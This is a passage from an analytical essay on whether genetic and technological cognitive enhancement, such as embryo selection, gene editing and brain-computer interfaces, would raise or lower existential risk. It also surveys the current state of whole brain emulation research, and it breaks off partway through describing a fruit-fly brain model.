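Polygenic scores have improved a good deal since 2019. Lin's *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (2026) reports that they can now explain up to 18% of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes. But most studies compare unrelated people, while parents are choosing between siblings. A score can predict differences between unrelated people partly because it reflects their ancestry or home environment, which siblings share. Researchers disagree about how much less accurate scores are within families. Some company tests suggest that a score keeps nearly nine-tenths of its strength, but Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) found a larger loss when they compared pairs of siblings in academic data.

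The boldest commercial claim comes from Nucleus Genomics, a startup that released a new intelligence score in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that, according to the company's whitepaper, the score explains about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability between siblings. That is an r of about 0.44, for which the formula gives a gain of 7.1 points from choosing the best of ten embryos and 5.4 from the best of five. Nucleus advertises 14 points, which is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos and twice the gain over an average one. Only parents who would otherwise have implanted the worst embryo would gain that much. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) noted that Shulman and Bostrom's figures imply a gap of about 23 points on the same measure.

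The 19% is also corrected for the test's unreliability. Nucleus checked its genetic score on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. The Biobank's reasoning test has thirteen questions and takes a few minutes, and people who take it twice often get different results. This noise makes the genetic score look less predictive of underlying ability than it is, so the correction is reasonable for estimating that ability. But if the test's reliability is about 0.6, a commonly used estimate, the uncorrected share is between 11% and 12%, and the gain for ten embryos falls to about 5.5 points.

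Outside estimates are similar. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis, estimates a gain of about 6 points from selecting among ten embryos, and compares this with the 8 points by which a person's score typically changes when they retake a test a month later. *How to Make Superbabies*, written by an enthusiast for much stronger methods, also gives about 6. The sceptics and the sellers therefore roughly agree on the average gain, but disagree about whether it is worth selling to a couple with five embryos.

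Gains in real clinics are smaller than the formula suggests. The embryo with the best score may not survive freezing, may fail to implant, or may miscarry, and the couple must then use the next best. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis from 2016 and 2017, modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients. In its model, a score that would add about 3 points with ten embryos and no losses added only 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. If gains grow in proportion to accuracy, Nucleus's 7 points would shrink to roughly 1 to 1.6 for similar patients. Younger people who chose IVF in order to select embryos would lose less, because they would have more and healthier eggs.

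The Carmi Lab lists further drawbacks. Scores built mostly on data from Europeans work considerably worse for everyone else. Parents who also want a tall or healthy child must give up some of the gain in IQ, because the best embryo for one trait is seldom the best for another. Genetic variants associated with higher intelligence are also associated with a higher risk of anorexia and autism.

Several companies sell this service anyway. Herasight screens embryos for IQ, height and longevity as well as disease, according to *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026). CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that Nucleus says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits such as height, eye colour and intelligence. A week before Nucleus launched its new score, the American advertising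 industry's own watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately tell parents which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already concluded, in December 2025, that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening, but neither body can forbid it. Live Science (2026) points out that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before it is used, and that little compels companies to disclose the studies behind their products.

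Whether parents can try to select embryos for intelligence therefore depends more on the law than on the science. It is legal in the United States, but clinics in the United Kingdom cannot offer it because they may test embryos only for serious medical conditions that the regulator has approved.

### Repeated selection on lab-grown eggs and sperm

The number of eggs limits ordinary embryo selection. If laboratories could turn skin or blood cells into eggs, a technique called in vitro gametogenesis, a couple might choose among hundreds of embryos. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* reports that Herasight treats the technique as a priority for this reason. But the returns from a single round of selection soon diminish. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates a gain of 10.5 points from 100 embryos and only 11.5 from 200.

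The large figures at the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's table come from a different use of the same technique, which they call iterated embryo selection:

1. Score a batch of embryos and keep the best.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and grow them into eggs and sperm, which Shulman and Bostrom suppose would take six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes have added up, then implant the result.

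This is selective breeding without waiting for each generation to grow up. Each round starts from a higher average and reshuffles the DNA, which creates new variation to choose from. Ten rounds might take five years, compared with more than two centuries for ten human generations.

Nobody has measured the effect in people. The table's figures are upper limits and assume the same mature accuracy as the rest of the table. At Nucleus's claimed accuracy, the limit for five generations would be about 40 points instead of 65. Accuracy would also tend to decline with each round, because most variants in a score are only markers located near the variants that affect IQ, and the reshuffling of DNA separates them. A gain of 130 points would mean an IQ of 230, far outside the range of the people whose DNA was used to train the scores. We can only guess whether the effects of thousands of variants would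 keep adding up that far beyond any known human.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have bred live mice from such eggs, but the process in humans has to be reliable over several rounds before anyone could responsibly implant the resulting embryos. Breeding from a few embryos causes inbreeding, so the process needs many donors or has to use part of its selection to remove harmful variants. The children would also be less closely related to the people raising them, which Shulman and Bostrom expected to reduce demand. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guesses that the first embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million, a cost that could be spread across many children.

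### Editing embryos

Gene editing changes DNA directly, usually with CRISPR, a tool that cuts a genome at a chosen place. It doesn't depend on the number of embryos, and it could introduce useful variants that neither parent carries. In principle, there is no obvious limit to how much it could enhance cognition.

Editing requires knowing which variants cause differences in intelligence, which selection does not. The genetic score used in selection may rely on a marker that has no effect itself, because an embryo normally inherits it along with a nearby variant that does. Editing the marker would do nothing, so editors must find the causal variant. They must also change a great many such variants, since each has a very small effect, and every cut may damage the DNA elsewhere. Nobody has yet shown that editing affects human intelligence.

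The law is a further obstacle. Since the end of 2015, the US Congress has used the Food and Drug Administration's budget to stop the agency from considering trials of deliberately edited embryos, and no such trial can lawfully start without the agency's permission. China imprisoned He Jiankui, who announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018. Companies have entered the field anyway. Preventive, an American startup, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether editing could safely prevent inherited disease. Safe methods for correcting one faulty gene would be a small step towards editing for intelligence, which depends on thousands of genes.

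### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records the electrical activity of neurons, and software translates it into commands. Some devices can also send signals into the brain by stimulating neurons. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, put its first implant into a person in January 2024, and people with paralysis have used its device to control a computer by intending to move. The results so far are medical, though Musk has talked of eventually merging human minds with AI. In one of the best academic tests, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman who could no longer talk intelligibly, at 62 words a minute, which was a great improvement for her but well under half the speed of ordinary conversation.

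No implant has been shown to make a healthy person more intelligent. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that one soon would, because healthy people can already take in information through their eyes far faster than they can make sense of it. A faster connection would not help them make sense of it any faster. Surgery also carries a risk of infection and bleeding, which a paralysed patient may accept but a healthy scientist who can already use a keyboard probably would not.

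### The delay before each method could matter

A method that works on embryos affects research or government only once the children have grown up. The table uses 25 as the age when someone begins original research.

| Method | When people could use it | When it could affect research or government |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | Now | Within a few years for students, longer for children |
| Better infant nutrition | Now | After 20 years or more |
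| Stimulant drugs | Now | The same day |
| Embryo selection | Now, with small gains | From about 2050 |
| Repeated selection on lab-grown cells | Perhaps ten years, perhaps several decades | From the mid-2060s at the earliest |
| Embryo editing for intelligence | Unknown | 25 years after the first births |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Unknown | Soon after a device works, since adults could use it |

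An embryo chosen at the end of 2026 would be born in 2027 and turn 25 in 2052. The first baby from polygenic selection was born in mid-2020, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, and will turn 25 in 2045. Effects on government would take longer, because few people run a ministry before their forties. The date for repeated selection assumes ten years to develop the technique and two or three more for five rounds of breeding. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* warns that stem-cell research has no steady trend from which to forecast either period.

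Few children would be involved at first. According to the same analysis, IVF is unlikely ever to account for more than about a tenth of American births. If it reached a tenth, and all those children gained the full 7 points, the average IQ of their generation would rise by 0.7 points. The share of people above 145, about one in 740 today, would grow by roughly a third, because a small shift in a bell curve has a large effect at its edge.

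## How smarter people would change the risk

### Faster research

A gain too small to notice in one person could still matter if millions of people had it. In *Three Ways to Advance Science*, Bostrom (2008) imagined a cheap, safe drug that improved all-round mental performance by 1%. He estimated that if all of the world's 10 million scientists benefited, science would speed up about as much as if 100,000 new scientists had joined them. He added that even Einstein or Darwin in their prime could not have had so great an impact.

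The estimate treats progress as proportional to the number of scientists multiplied by how well each one thinks. That may be roughly right at any one moment, but the benefit would probably fade. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) discusses figures showing that the transistor density of computer chips had grown by about 35% a year since 1971, but that keeping up this pace took eighteen times as many researchers by 2018. The workforce had grown by about 6% a year just to stop progress from slowing, so a one-time gain of 1% equals about two months of that growth. Bostrom's comparison could also underestimate the benefit. If breakthroughs such as general relativity come mostly from a few exceptional people, a method that produced more such people would do more than the same average gain spread evenly.

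Faster science does not in itself raise or lower existential risk. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a device that speeds up everything, and notes that it would change nothing because events would happen in the same order and with the same results. But enhancement would speed up some things more than others. Technology and institutions might develop faster while asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions became no more frequent, so humanity would spend fewer years exposed to natural dangers before it could defend against them. This benefit would be small, because natural dangers pose little risk over a century. Bostrom links most of the biggest risks to future technology, which enhancement would also bring closer.

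The case for enhancement therefore depends on whether protective research would gain more from it than dangerous research. Bostrom thought it would. Engineers made cars safer by studying crashes, but nobody could improve the control of superintelligent AI that way if the first serious failure left no chance to try again. The problem would have to be solved in advance, which takes foresight and careful reasoning, and smarter people would presumably be better at both. Building the AI also takes insight, but much of the work consists of acquiring faster hardware and learning from trial and error, which higher intelligence would speed up less. Bostrom also expected smarter people to be more likely to see that precautions were needed.

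Suppose that at the present pace a dangerous technology will be ready in 20 years and the safeguard against it in 24. If enhancement doubled the speed of work on both, they would be ready in 10 and 12 years. The unprotected period would shrink from four years to two, which would halve the state risk, but the technology would still arrive first. For the safeguard to be ready in time, work on it would have to speed up by a factor at least 20% larger, which means 2.4 instead of 2 in this example.

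The main objection is that talented people tend to go where there is money and prestige, whatever their talents are best suited to. Some of the most gifted physicists of the twentieth century built the atomic bomb. By most accounts, only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project on grounds of conscience, after he learned that Germany was not building a bomb. In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which few AI safety organisations could match.

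In the example, suppose that 100 researchers are working on the dangerous technology and 10 on the safeguard, and that enhancement adds the equivalent of 11 more. If these divide 10 to 1, like the existing researchers, both projects speed up by 10% and the safeguard still comes second. It comes first only if at least three of the 11 work on it, which is three times the share among existing researchers. Bostrom's argument lowers this requirement, since each safeguard researcher may gain more from being smarter, but nobody has measured how much more.

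A drug that improved the thinking of working adults would leave them in their present jobs, so its effect on risk would depend on whether insight is worth more in protective work than in work that creates risk. Children with enhanced intelligence would choose their careers decades from now, and funders could influence that choice by paying for protective research. Bostrom's argument seems sound for problems that allow no trial and error, but weaker for biology, where the same laboratory skills can produce a vaccine or a more dangerous pathogen.

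An essay in Slate raises the possibility that there are dangers no human can now understand, because our brains cannot form the necessary concepts. People with much greater abilities might recognize such a danger in time. This is possible in principle but gives little guidance, since the same people might also form concepts that let them build something worse.

### Cooperation and judgement

Many of the worst dangers involve people who would all be better off if they cooperated but are each tempted to cheat. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested whether intelligence helps in such situations. According to a working paper of almost the same title (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016, later revised), the experiments involved 792 people, nearly all of them students who had never taken a course in game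 theory. In the main version, participants took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play games for money, in groups sorted by their scores, without being told how they had been sorted.

The most important game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, players got 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so a pair could expect three more rounds on average. Defecting against a cooperative partner gained a player 2 points at once, but could lose them 23 points in every later round if the partner stopped cooperating.

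Both groups at first cooperated at similar rates. With experience, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring group but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring group. The gap appeared only in games where cheating brought an immediate reward and a later loss. In a game where nobody could gain by deserting a partner who cooperated, both groups soon learned to cooperate and kept doing so. People with lower scores more often failed to follow through on a strategy and took the immediate reward instead, which Proto and colleagues think is the main reason for the gap.

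When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session of high scorers. So the smarter players were not more generous in general. They cooperated mainly when they could expect to benefit. The experimenters also sorted some participants by personality. Agreeable people cooperated more at first, but unlike intelligence, neither agreeableness nor conscientiousness had a lasting effect on cooperation in this setting.

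In groups that mixed high and low scorers, cooperation rose among both, and the low scorers did better than they would have among themselves. Proto and colleagues suggest that the more able players may have taught the others. If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, enhancing some people would make others more cooperative too. But the players didn't know each other's scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how they and their partners had scored on a test of ability, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell markedly. The more intelligent players cooperated less once they knew their partner was less able. A society in which everybody knew who had been enhanced might have the same problem.

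Avoiding catastrophe also takes good judgement. Slate's essay points out that people with higher IQs tend to live longer and be healthier, perhaps partly because they make fewer dangerous mistakes. A smarter population might therefore be less likely to destroy itself by accident. That inference is reasonable for technical tasks, such as an engineer noticing a stuck valve, but less convincing for political questions, where people often have a reason to prefer one answer.

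In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues showed about 1,100 Americans a small table of numbers that was easy to misread. They told some participants that it came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that it showed the effect of gun control on crime. People who were good with numbers read the skin-cream table more accurately than others. With the gun-control table, their skill helped them mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people disagreed with each other the most. Attempts to reproduce this pattern have had mixed results. A more modest finding has held up better. In a 2013 review, Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak concluded that the tendency to favour one's own side when weighing evidence has very little to do with intelligence. Raising IQ might not make this bias worse, but there is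 little reason to expect that it would remove it.

These findings apply only partly to states. A laboratory player meets a series of partners within 45 minutes, sees exactly what each one did, and loses a few pence by trusting the wrong person. A government deals with the same few rivals for decades and often cannot tell whether they are cheating. It may also be replaced before its restraint brings benefits, which makes its position more like the short games in which intelligence helped little. Players can also learn from their mistakes in later rounds, which governments could not do after a nuclear war.

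Intelligent people can also help a state break its treaties. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them highly trained scientists. But more intelligent diplomats might write treaties that are easier to verify, and more intelligent voters might reward leaders for keeping them. These effects are plausible, but inferring them from what the experiments measured requires several further assumptions.

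### The power to do harm

In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that smarter people could make the world more dangerous even if almost all of them were decent. They later developed the argument in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Harris's *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) quotes the five steps of the original argument, which are roughly as follows.

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
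2. As science advances, small groups and even individuals become able to harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed this up.
3. In a population of billions, a few people will want to do so, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals to that extent, or is likely to soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes it worse still until effective moral enhancement exists.

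Persson and Savulescu use "moral enhancement" to mean mainly strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, if necessary by drugs or genetic changes. They concluded that it should be compulsory if safe methods were ever developed. According to Sotala's (2012) review of their book, they believe that human morality evolved for cooperation in small groups and is poorly suited to dangers such as weapons of mass destruction and climate change, which require sacrifices for strangers.

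John Harris, a British bioethicist, disputed the first step. Persson and Savulescu had cited a gunman who killed 32 people at an American university in a few minutes, and claimed that it is almost never possible to save as many in that time. Harris replied with Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. He added that vaccination had wiped out smallpox, which may have killed 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century.

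Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answered that Schuringa could save those lives only because someone else had put them in danger. A driver passing a crowd could kill several people on any day, but most drivers will never have the chance to save as many. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign in every country, whereas spreading a disease takes less time and less medical knowledge. They compared a human life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards in place to stand but falls if somebody removes one.

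Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument about existential risk in this exchange. Somebody might be able to make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, which they call Ultimate Harm, but nobody could guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. A defender who stops one attack must still stop the next. Even so, attackers may not usually win, because a single defence, such as a vaccine or a monitoring system, can stop many attacks, and enhancement would also help the people who design defences.

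Harris's second objection was that catastrophe can happen without malice. He cited the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its global village idiots. Nuclear accidents such as Chernobyl came from mistakes, and smarter people might make fewer of them. Persson and Savulescu accepted that incompetence is also dangerous, but they had claimed only that moral improvement is necessary for safety, not that it is sufficient.

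Harris also thought Persson and Savulescu were recommending that cognitive enhancement wait until moral enhancement was ready, and pointed out that people would die in the meantime of causes that faster science might have prevented. Other critics read them similarly. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, argued that waiting would defeat its own purpose, because nobody can develop biological moral enhancement without much more science. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extended Harris's worry about delay to moral enhancement itself. Persson and Savulescu denied wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold. In their 2011 reply, they asked why some of the research that cognitive enhancement sped up could not be directed towards moral enhancement, so that humanity had both.

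But Persson and Savulescu also went further than before. They speculated that, since the invention of weapons able to destroy the world, technological development has been for the worse, all things considered, for as long as people cannot handle those weapons responsibly. This view is hard to reconcile with enthusiasm for faster science unless faster science would produce moral enhancement soon enough. They admitted that moral enhancement might take too long.

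Fenton also objected to how they weighed the risks. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which it would be almost crazy to enter. She replied that the gains are not small for people who live with disease or failing crops, and that refusing to enhance people could be fatal too. Only the second point bears on existential risk. Her example was climate change, which she thought humanity would almost certainly fail to solve without enhanced scientists. That now looks too pessimistic, because ordinary scientists and engineers have made solar power and batteries far cheaper since she wrote. Her general point still holds, since a danger with a deadline is a reason to pursue enhancement sooner.

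### How many malefactors would cancel the benefit

Whether the third step outweighs the benefits of enhancement depends partly on the numbers. Suppose that humanity faces an existential risk of 0.1% a year, and that making people smarter in general lowers it by a tenth, or 1 in 10,000 a year. The table shows how many additional malefactors, people both able and willing to attempt the destruction of humanity, would cancel that benefit. The last column assumes that one capable person in a million is willing. All the figures are invented.

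| Each malefactor's yearly chance of success | Extra malefactors that cancel the benefit | Extra capable people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 million |

If an IQ above 145 made someone capable, and IQs worldwide followed the standard bell curve, about 11 million people would be capable today. Suppose embryo selection raised the IQs of a tenth of the world's children by 7 points. Once a tenth of the whole population had this gain, about 3.5 million more people would be above 145. If one in a million of them were willing to do harm, there would be three or four more malefactors, who would cancel about a third of the benefit in the middle row. If one in 100,000 were willing, there would be 35 more, and the harm would be more than three times the benefit.

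In this example, the number of malefactors grows by about a third at either level of willingness, so better defences could offset the increase in danger from them by cutting each one's chance of success by a quarter. The result also depends on whether intelligence affects willingness. Slate's essay describes the hope that better reasoning would free people from fanatical beliefs by helping them see other points of view, but gives Ted Kaczynski, a Harvard-educated mathematician who sent bombs through the post, as a counterexample. It concludes that enhancement might make such people more dangerous, since they would know more about how to kill and perhaps brood more on human suffering.

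Real attacks suggest that the chance of success is very low even for able people. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that hoped to bring about the end of the world, had ample money and recruited university-trained scientists. Its attempts to use biological weapons failed, and its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed just over a dozen people. This is reassuring about the technology of 1995, but Persson and Savulescu worried about later technology, which might let someone of ordinary ability do what Aum's scientists could not. If so, enhancement would increase the danger mostly by bringing that technology sooner, and only slightly by producing a few more brilliant criminals.

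### Whether moral enhancement works

Harris thought that the best way to make people more moral was to help them think. He argued that racism usually rests on false beliefs about other people, which education can correct. Persson and Savulescu agreed that education helps, but pointed out that people often fail to do what they know is right. Learning that racism rests on mistakes does not remove every hostile reaction to strangers. The results on political reasoning above partly support Persson and Savulescu, since greater ability did not reliably make people fairer to the other side. The results on cooperation support Harris, because in those games the smarter players were the ones who stuck to a cooperative plan.

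Attempts to improve moral behaviour directly have not achieved much. The hormone oxytocin looked promising in a 2005 experiment, where people who inhaled it entrusted more money to strangers, but Carolyn Declerck and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in a larger study published in 2020. Other experiments suggested that oxytocin makes people favour their own group, which is the opposite of what Persson and Savulescu want. A 2017 review, *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, found that stimulating the brain through the skull is more likely to shift particular kinds of moral decision than to make people more moral in general. Persson and Savulescu's own example of a biological method that works is hormonal castration. It suppresses a single drive, which reduces the risk that paedophiles will offend again, but it does not change their sense of justice.

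It is also unclear what would count as success. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, objects that the term "moral enhancement" presupposes a disputed view of morality. Sparrow adds that if a drug counts as moral enhancement because it makes people act more kindly, alcohol and ecstasy may count too. Harris worried that treatments that weakened strong dislikes would also weaken people's revulsion at murder and torture. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, the philosopher Tom Douglas defended changing emotions directly, but conceded that doing so recklessly, or guided by mistaken moral beliefs, could cause moral decline.

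Even a treatment that worked would have to reach the right people. Persson and Savulescu's argument is about the tiny minority who want to cause mass death, who are the least likely to volunteer. Every country would have to enforce compulsory treatment, and a government able to do that could also decide which attitudes counted as immoral. Harris added that a treatment that only reduces malevolence would leave some people malevolent even if everyone took it. A general increase in altruism might do more good by making voters and officials more willing to pay for protection than by changing the minds of terrorists.

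This weakens the conclusion that moral enhancement must come first. Waiting for it does little to protect anyone if it isn't available and wouldn't reach the most dangerous people anyway. Controls on dangerous materials and research would address the same threat without changing anyone's character.

### Unequal access, rivalry and loss of variety

The effects of enhancement also depend on who gets it. Embryo selection requires IVF, which costs well over $10,000 a cycle in the United States, so rich families will use it first. Unequal access matters for fairness however small the gains are, but it matters for existential risk mainly if it leads to lasting conflict or to a ruling group that nobody can ever remove. A gain of 5 or 7 IQ points would cause neither, since rich children already have larger advantages in schooling and connections. The danger would be more serious if a small group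 could buy 40 points or more and each generation used its wealth to buy the next improvement. The experiment by Lambrecht and colleagues suggests this could begin with enhanced people cooperating less with those they know to be less able.

Wide access would reduce the danger and probably increase the benefits. Fenton draws on the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who argued that cognitive enhancement has network effects: each person gains more from it when others have it too. A scientist, for example, does better work with capable colleagues. Buchanan used this to reject the assumption that enhancement helps individuals at society's expense. Network effects also give the first people to be enhanced a selfish reason to share the method.

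Rivalry between states could instead raise the risk. A government that expected its rivals to raise a cleverer generation might rush into methods that nobody had tested properly, or even consider war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained how a shift in power can lead two states to fight even when both would prefer a peaceful bargain. The rising state cannot convincingly promise not to exploit its strength later, so the declining one may attack while it still can. Enhancement could create such a shift, but a slow and uncertain one, because the children would need decades to grow up. A device that made adults much smarter within a year would be far more destabilising. Countries have long tried to raise the abilities of the next generation through schooling, and their rivals have usually responded by improving their own schools. China's imprisonment of He Jiankui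 suggests that governments don't yet regard edited children as a strategic asset.

Embryo selection could also make people more alike. If millions of parents used the same genetic score to choose embryos, they would all favour whatever it measured, and any hidden side effect would appear throughout a generation. This effect would probably be small with ordinary embryo selection, because parents choose only among their own embryos, but repeated selection from a few donors could have a much larger one. Less variety in thinking would also make unfamiliar dangers harder to notice, because researchers who think alike tend to overlook the same things. Using several scores and keeping records of how the children fare would reduce the risk at little cost.

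### Which effect is likely to be largest

The effect on research speed seems to matter most. It affects every technological danger and every defence, and it accounts for most of the harm that Persson and Savulescu fear, since it determines how soon ordinary people will have the means to kill on a vast scale. Faster research through enhancement would probably lower existential risk, but only slightly, because the foresight Bostrom describes favours protective work while money and prestige often draw people away from it. Records of where highly able graduates go, and of how many move into protective research when its funding grows, would test this. If few moved, enhancement would look considerably worse.

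The next most important effect is probably the direct increase in the number of malicious people capable of carrying out attacks. This raises the risk, but by how much depends on two numbers that nobody knows. Detailed histories of failed attacks would help, because they could show whether the attackers lacked intelligence or something that enhancement wouldn't supply, such as materials, money or time. If they usually lacked intelligence, this effect could matter more than research speed.

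Better cooperation has the best experimental support of the four, but the weakest connection to the decisions that could end civilisation. It would rank higher if smarter negotiators were found to reach longer-lasting agreements, particularly where cheating is hard to detect. Unequal access and rivalry matter least while the gains are a few IQ points, but they could matter most if someone developed a method that worked quickly, raised intelligence by 40 points or more, and remained available to only one country or class.

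## What whole brain emulation requires and how far it has come

Nobody has yet emulated the whole brain of any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap distinguished simulating a brain from emulating one. A simulation produces behaviour similar to the brain's from the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the most thorough recent survey, keeps this distinction.

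The survey's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. This difference matters to anyone who expects emulated people to keep human motives, because software that only imitates a person might behave quite differently from that person in an untested situation.

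A later web edition of the survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), sets out minimum requirements for a model to count as an emulation, though a model that meets them could still be a poor copy. An emulation must include nearly all the brain's neurons, an accurate map of their connections, and different cell types. It must also track individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which most neurons signal.

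### From a brain to a running model

The 2008 roadmap divided the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scans, and running the result. In practice there are six steps.

The first step is to preserve and scan the brain. Technicians fix it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The animal does not survive. The images show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, but reveal little about the molecules that determine how each synapse works. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that storing the images would take about half an exabyte (500 million gigabytes) for a mouse brain and at least 2,000 times as much for a human one.

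Next, software traces each neuron's branches from slice to slice to produce a connectome, the map of all the neurons and their connections. The software sometimes merges two cells or cuts one short, and people must find and correct the errors.

The third step is to work out how the mapped neurons behave. A connectome records how many synapses join two neurons, but a working model also has to include how strong those synapses are, how they change with learning, and how much input makes each cell fire. Researchers can measure some of this in living animals by recording neurons' activity or using light to switch chosen neurons on and off. They cannot yet reliably infer it from the images.

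A computer then runs the model, using the current state of every neuron to calculate its next state. Memory and the speed at which processors can exchange data limit this step.

The fifth step is to give the model a body. Engineers have to convert simulated light, touch and smell into spikes, and convert spikes in motor neurons into movements. Researchers have seldom measured these conversions in real animals, so engineers usually invent them.

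Finally, researchers compare the model with the original, though they have no agreed standard for passing. Because scanning destroys the brain, they can only use recordings made beforehand or other members of the species. Other flies may be good enough for testing a fly emulation, but other people would be of little use for checking whether an emulation had kept one person's memories.

The table shows how far researchers have taken these steps in five species, drawing mainly on the two editions of the survey.

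| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete maps | About half | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brains scanned, correction under way | About 80% of the brain | Particular circuits, such as one that controls the eyes |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for adults of both sexes | Tens of thousands | Whole-brain models that predict feeding and grooming |
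| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients | Trial runs with guessed wiring |

### Why data on living brains are the bottleneck

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the survey, concludes that the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, more than hardware or algorithms. The worm is the best evidence for this. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and any laptop could run simple models of its roughly 300 neurons, but nobody has emulated it yet. Even an advanced worm model that includes a body and surroundings covers only one kind of behaviour, not the whole nervous system, according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026).

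Nobody has recorded nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The widest recordings use dyes or proteins that glow when a neuron is active, and usually take between 1 and 30 images a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. They last minutes or hours, often with the animal's head held still. Even a perfect recording would not always show whether two neurons are connected, because neurons that fire together may both be responding to a third. To find out, researchers need to switch neurons on and off. They also need a wiring map and recordings from the same animal, and Zanichelli and colleagues found very few datasets that have both.

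The computing requirements look modest by comparison. The web edition estimates that a simple mouse model would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which four to seven of the largest current AI chips could provide together. A human model would need a thousand times as much memory and about 10 billion billion operations a second, so it would probably take a whole data centre.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, on 14,000 processors, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. Nobody knew how to wire such a network, so the researchers guessed the connections from an MRI scan, which cannot show single cells, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses.

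Hardware could become the bottleneck again if faithful copying requires much more detail, and nobody yet knows what level of detail is sufficient. The 2008 roadmap estimated that modelling the electrical activity within each neuron would take about 10,000 times as much computation as treating the neuron as a single simple unit.

The shortage of data may never go away for mammals. Researchers can spend years scanning dead tissue, but they have to record brain activity while the animal is alive, and most of a mouse's brain lies too deep for a microscope to see single cells. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then applying what they learn to mammals whose brains they can scan but not fully record.

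### How much the fly's wiring can predict

The fruit fly is the best test so far of what a brain's wiring alone can reveal. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium of hundreds of scientists and volunteers published a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned an earlier version of the map, with 127,400 neurons, into a working model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024).

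Every neuron in the model obeys the same equation:

T × dv/dt = g − (v − v₀)

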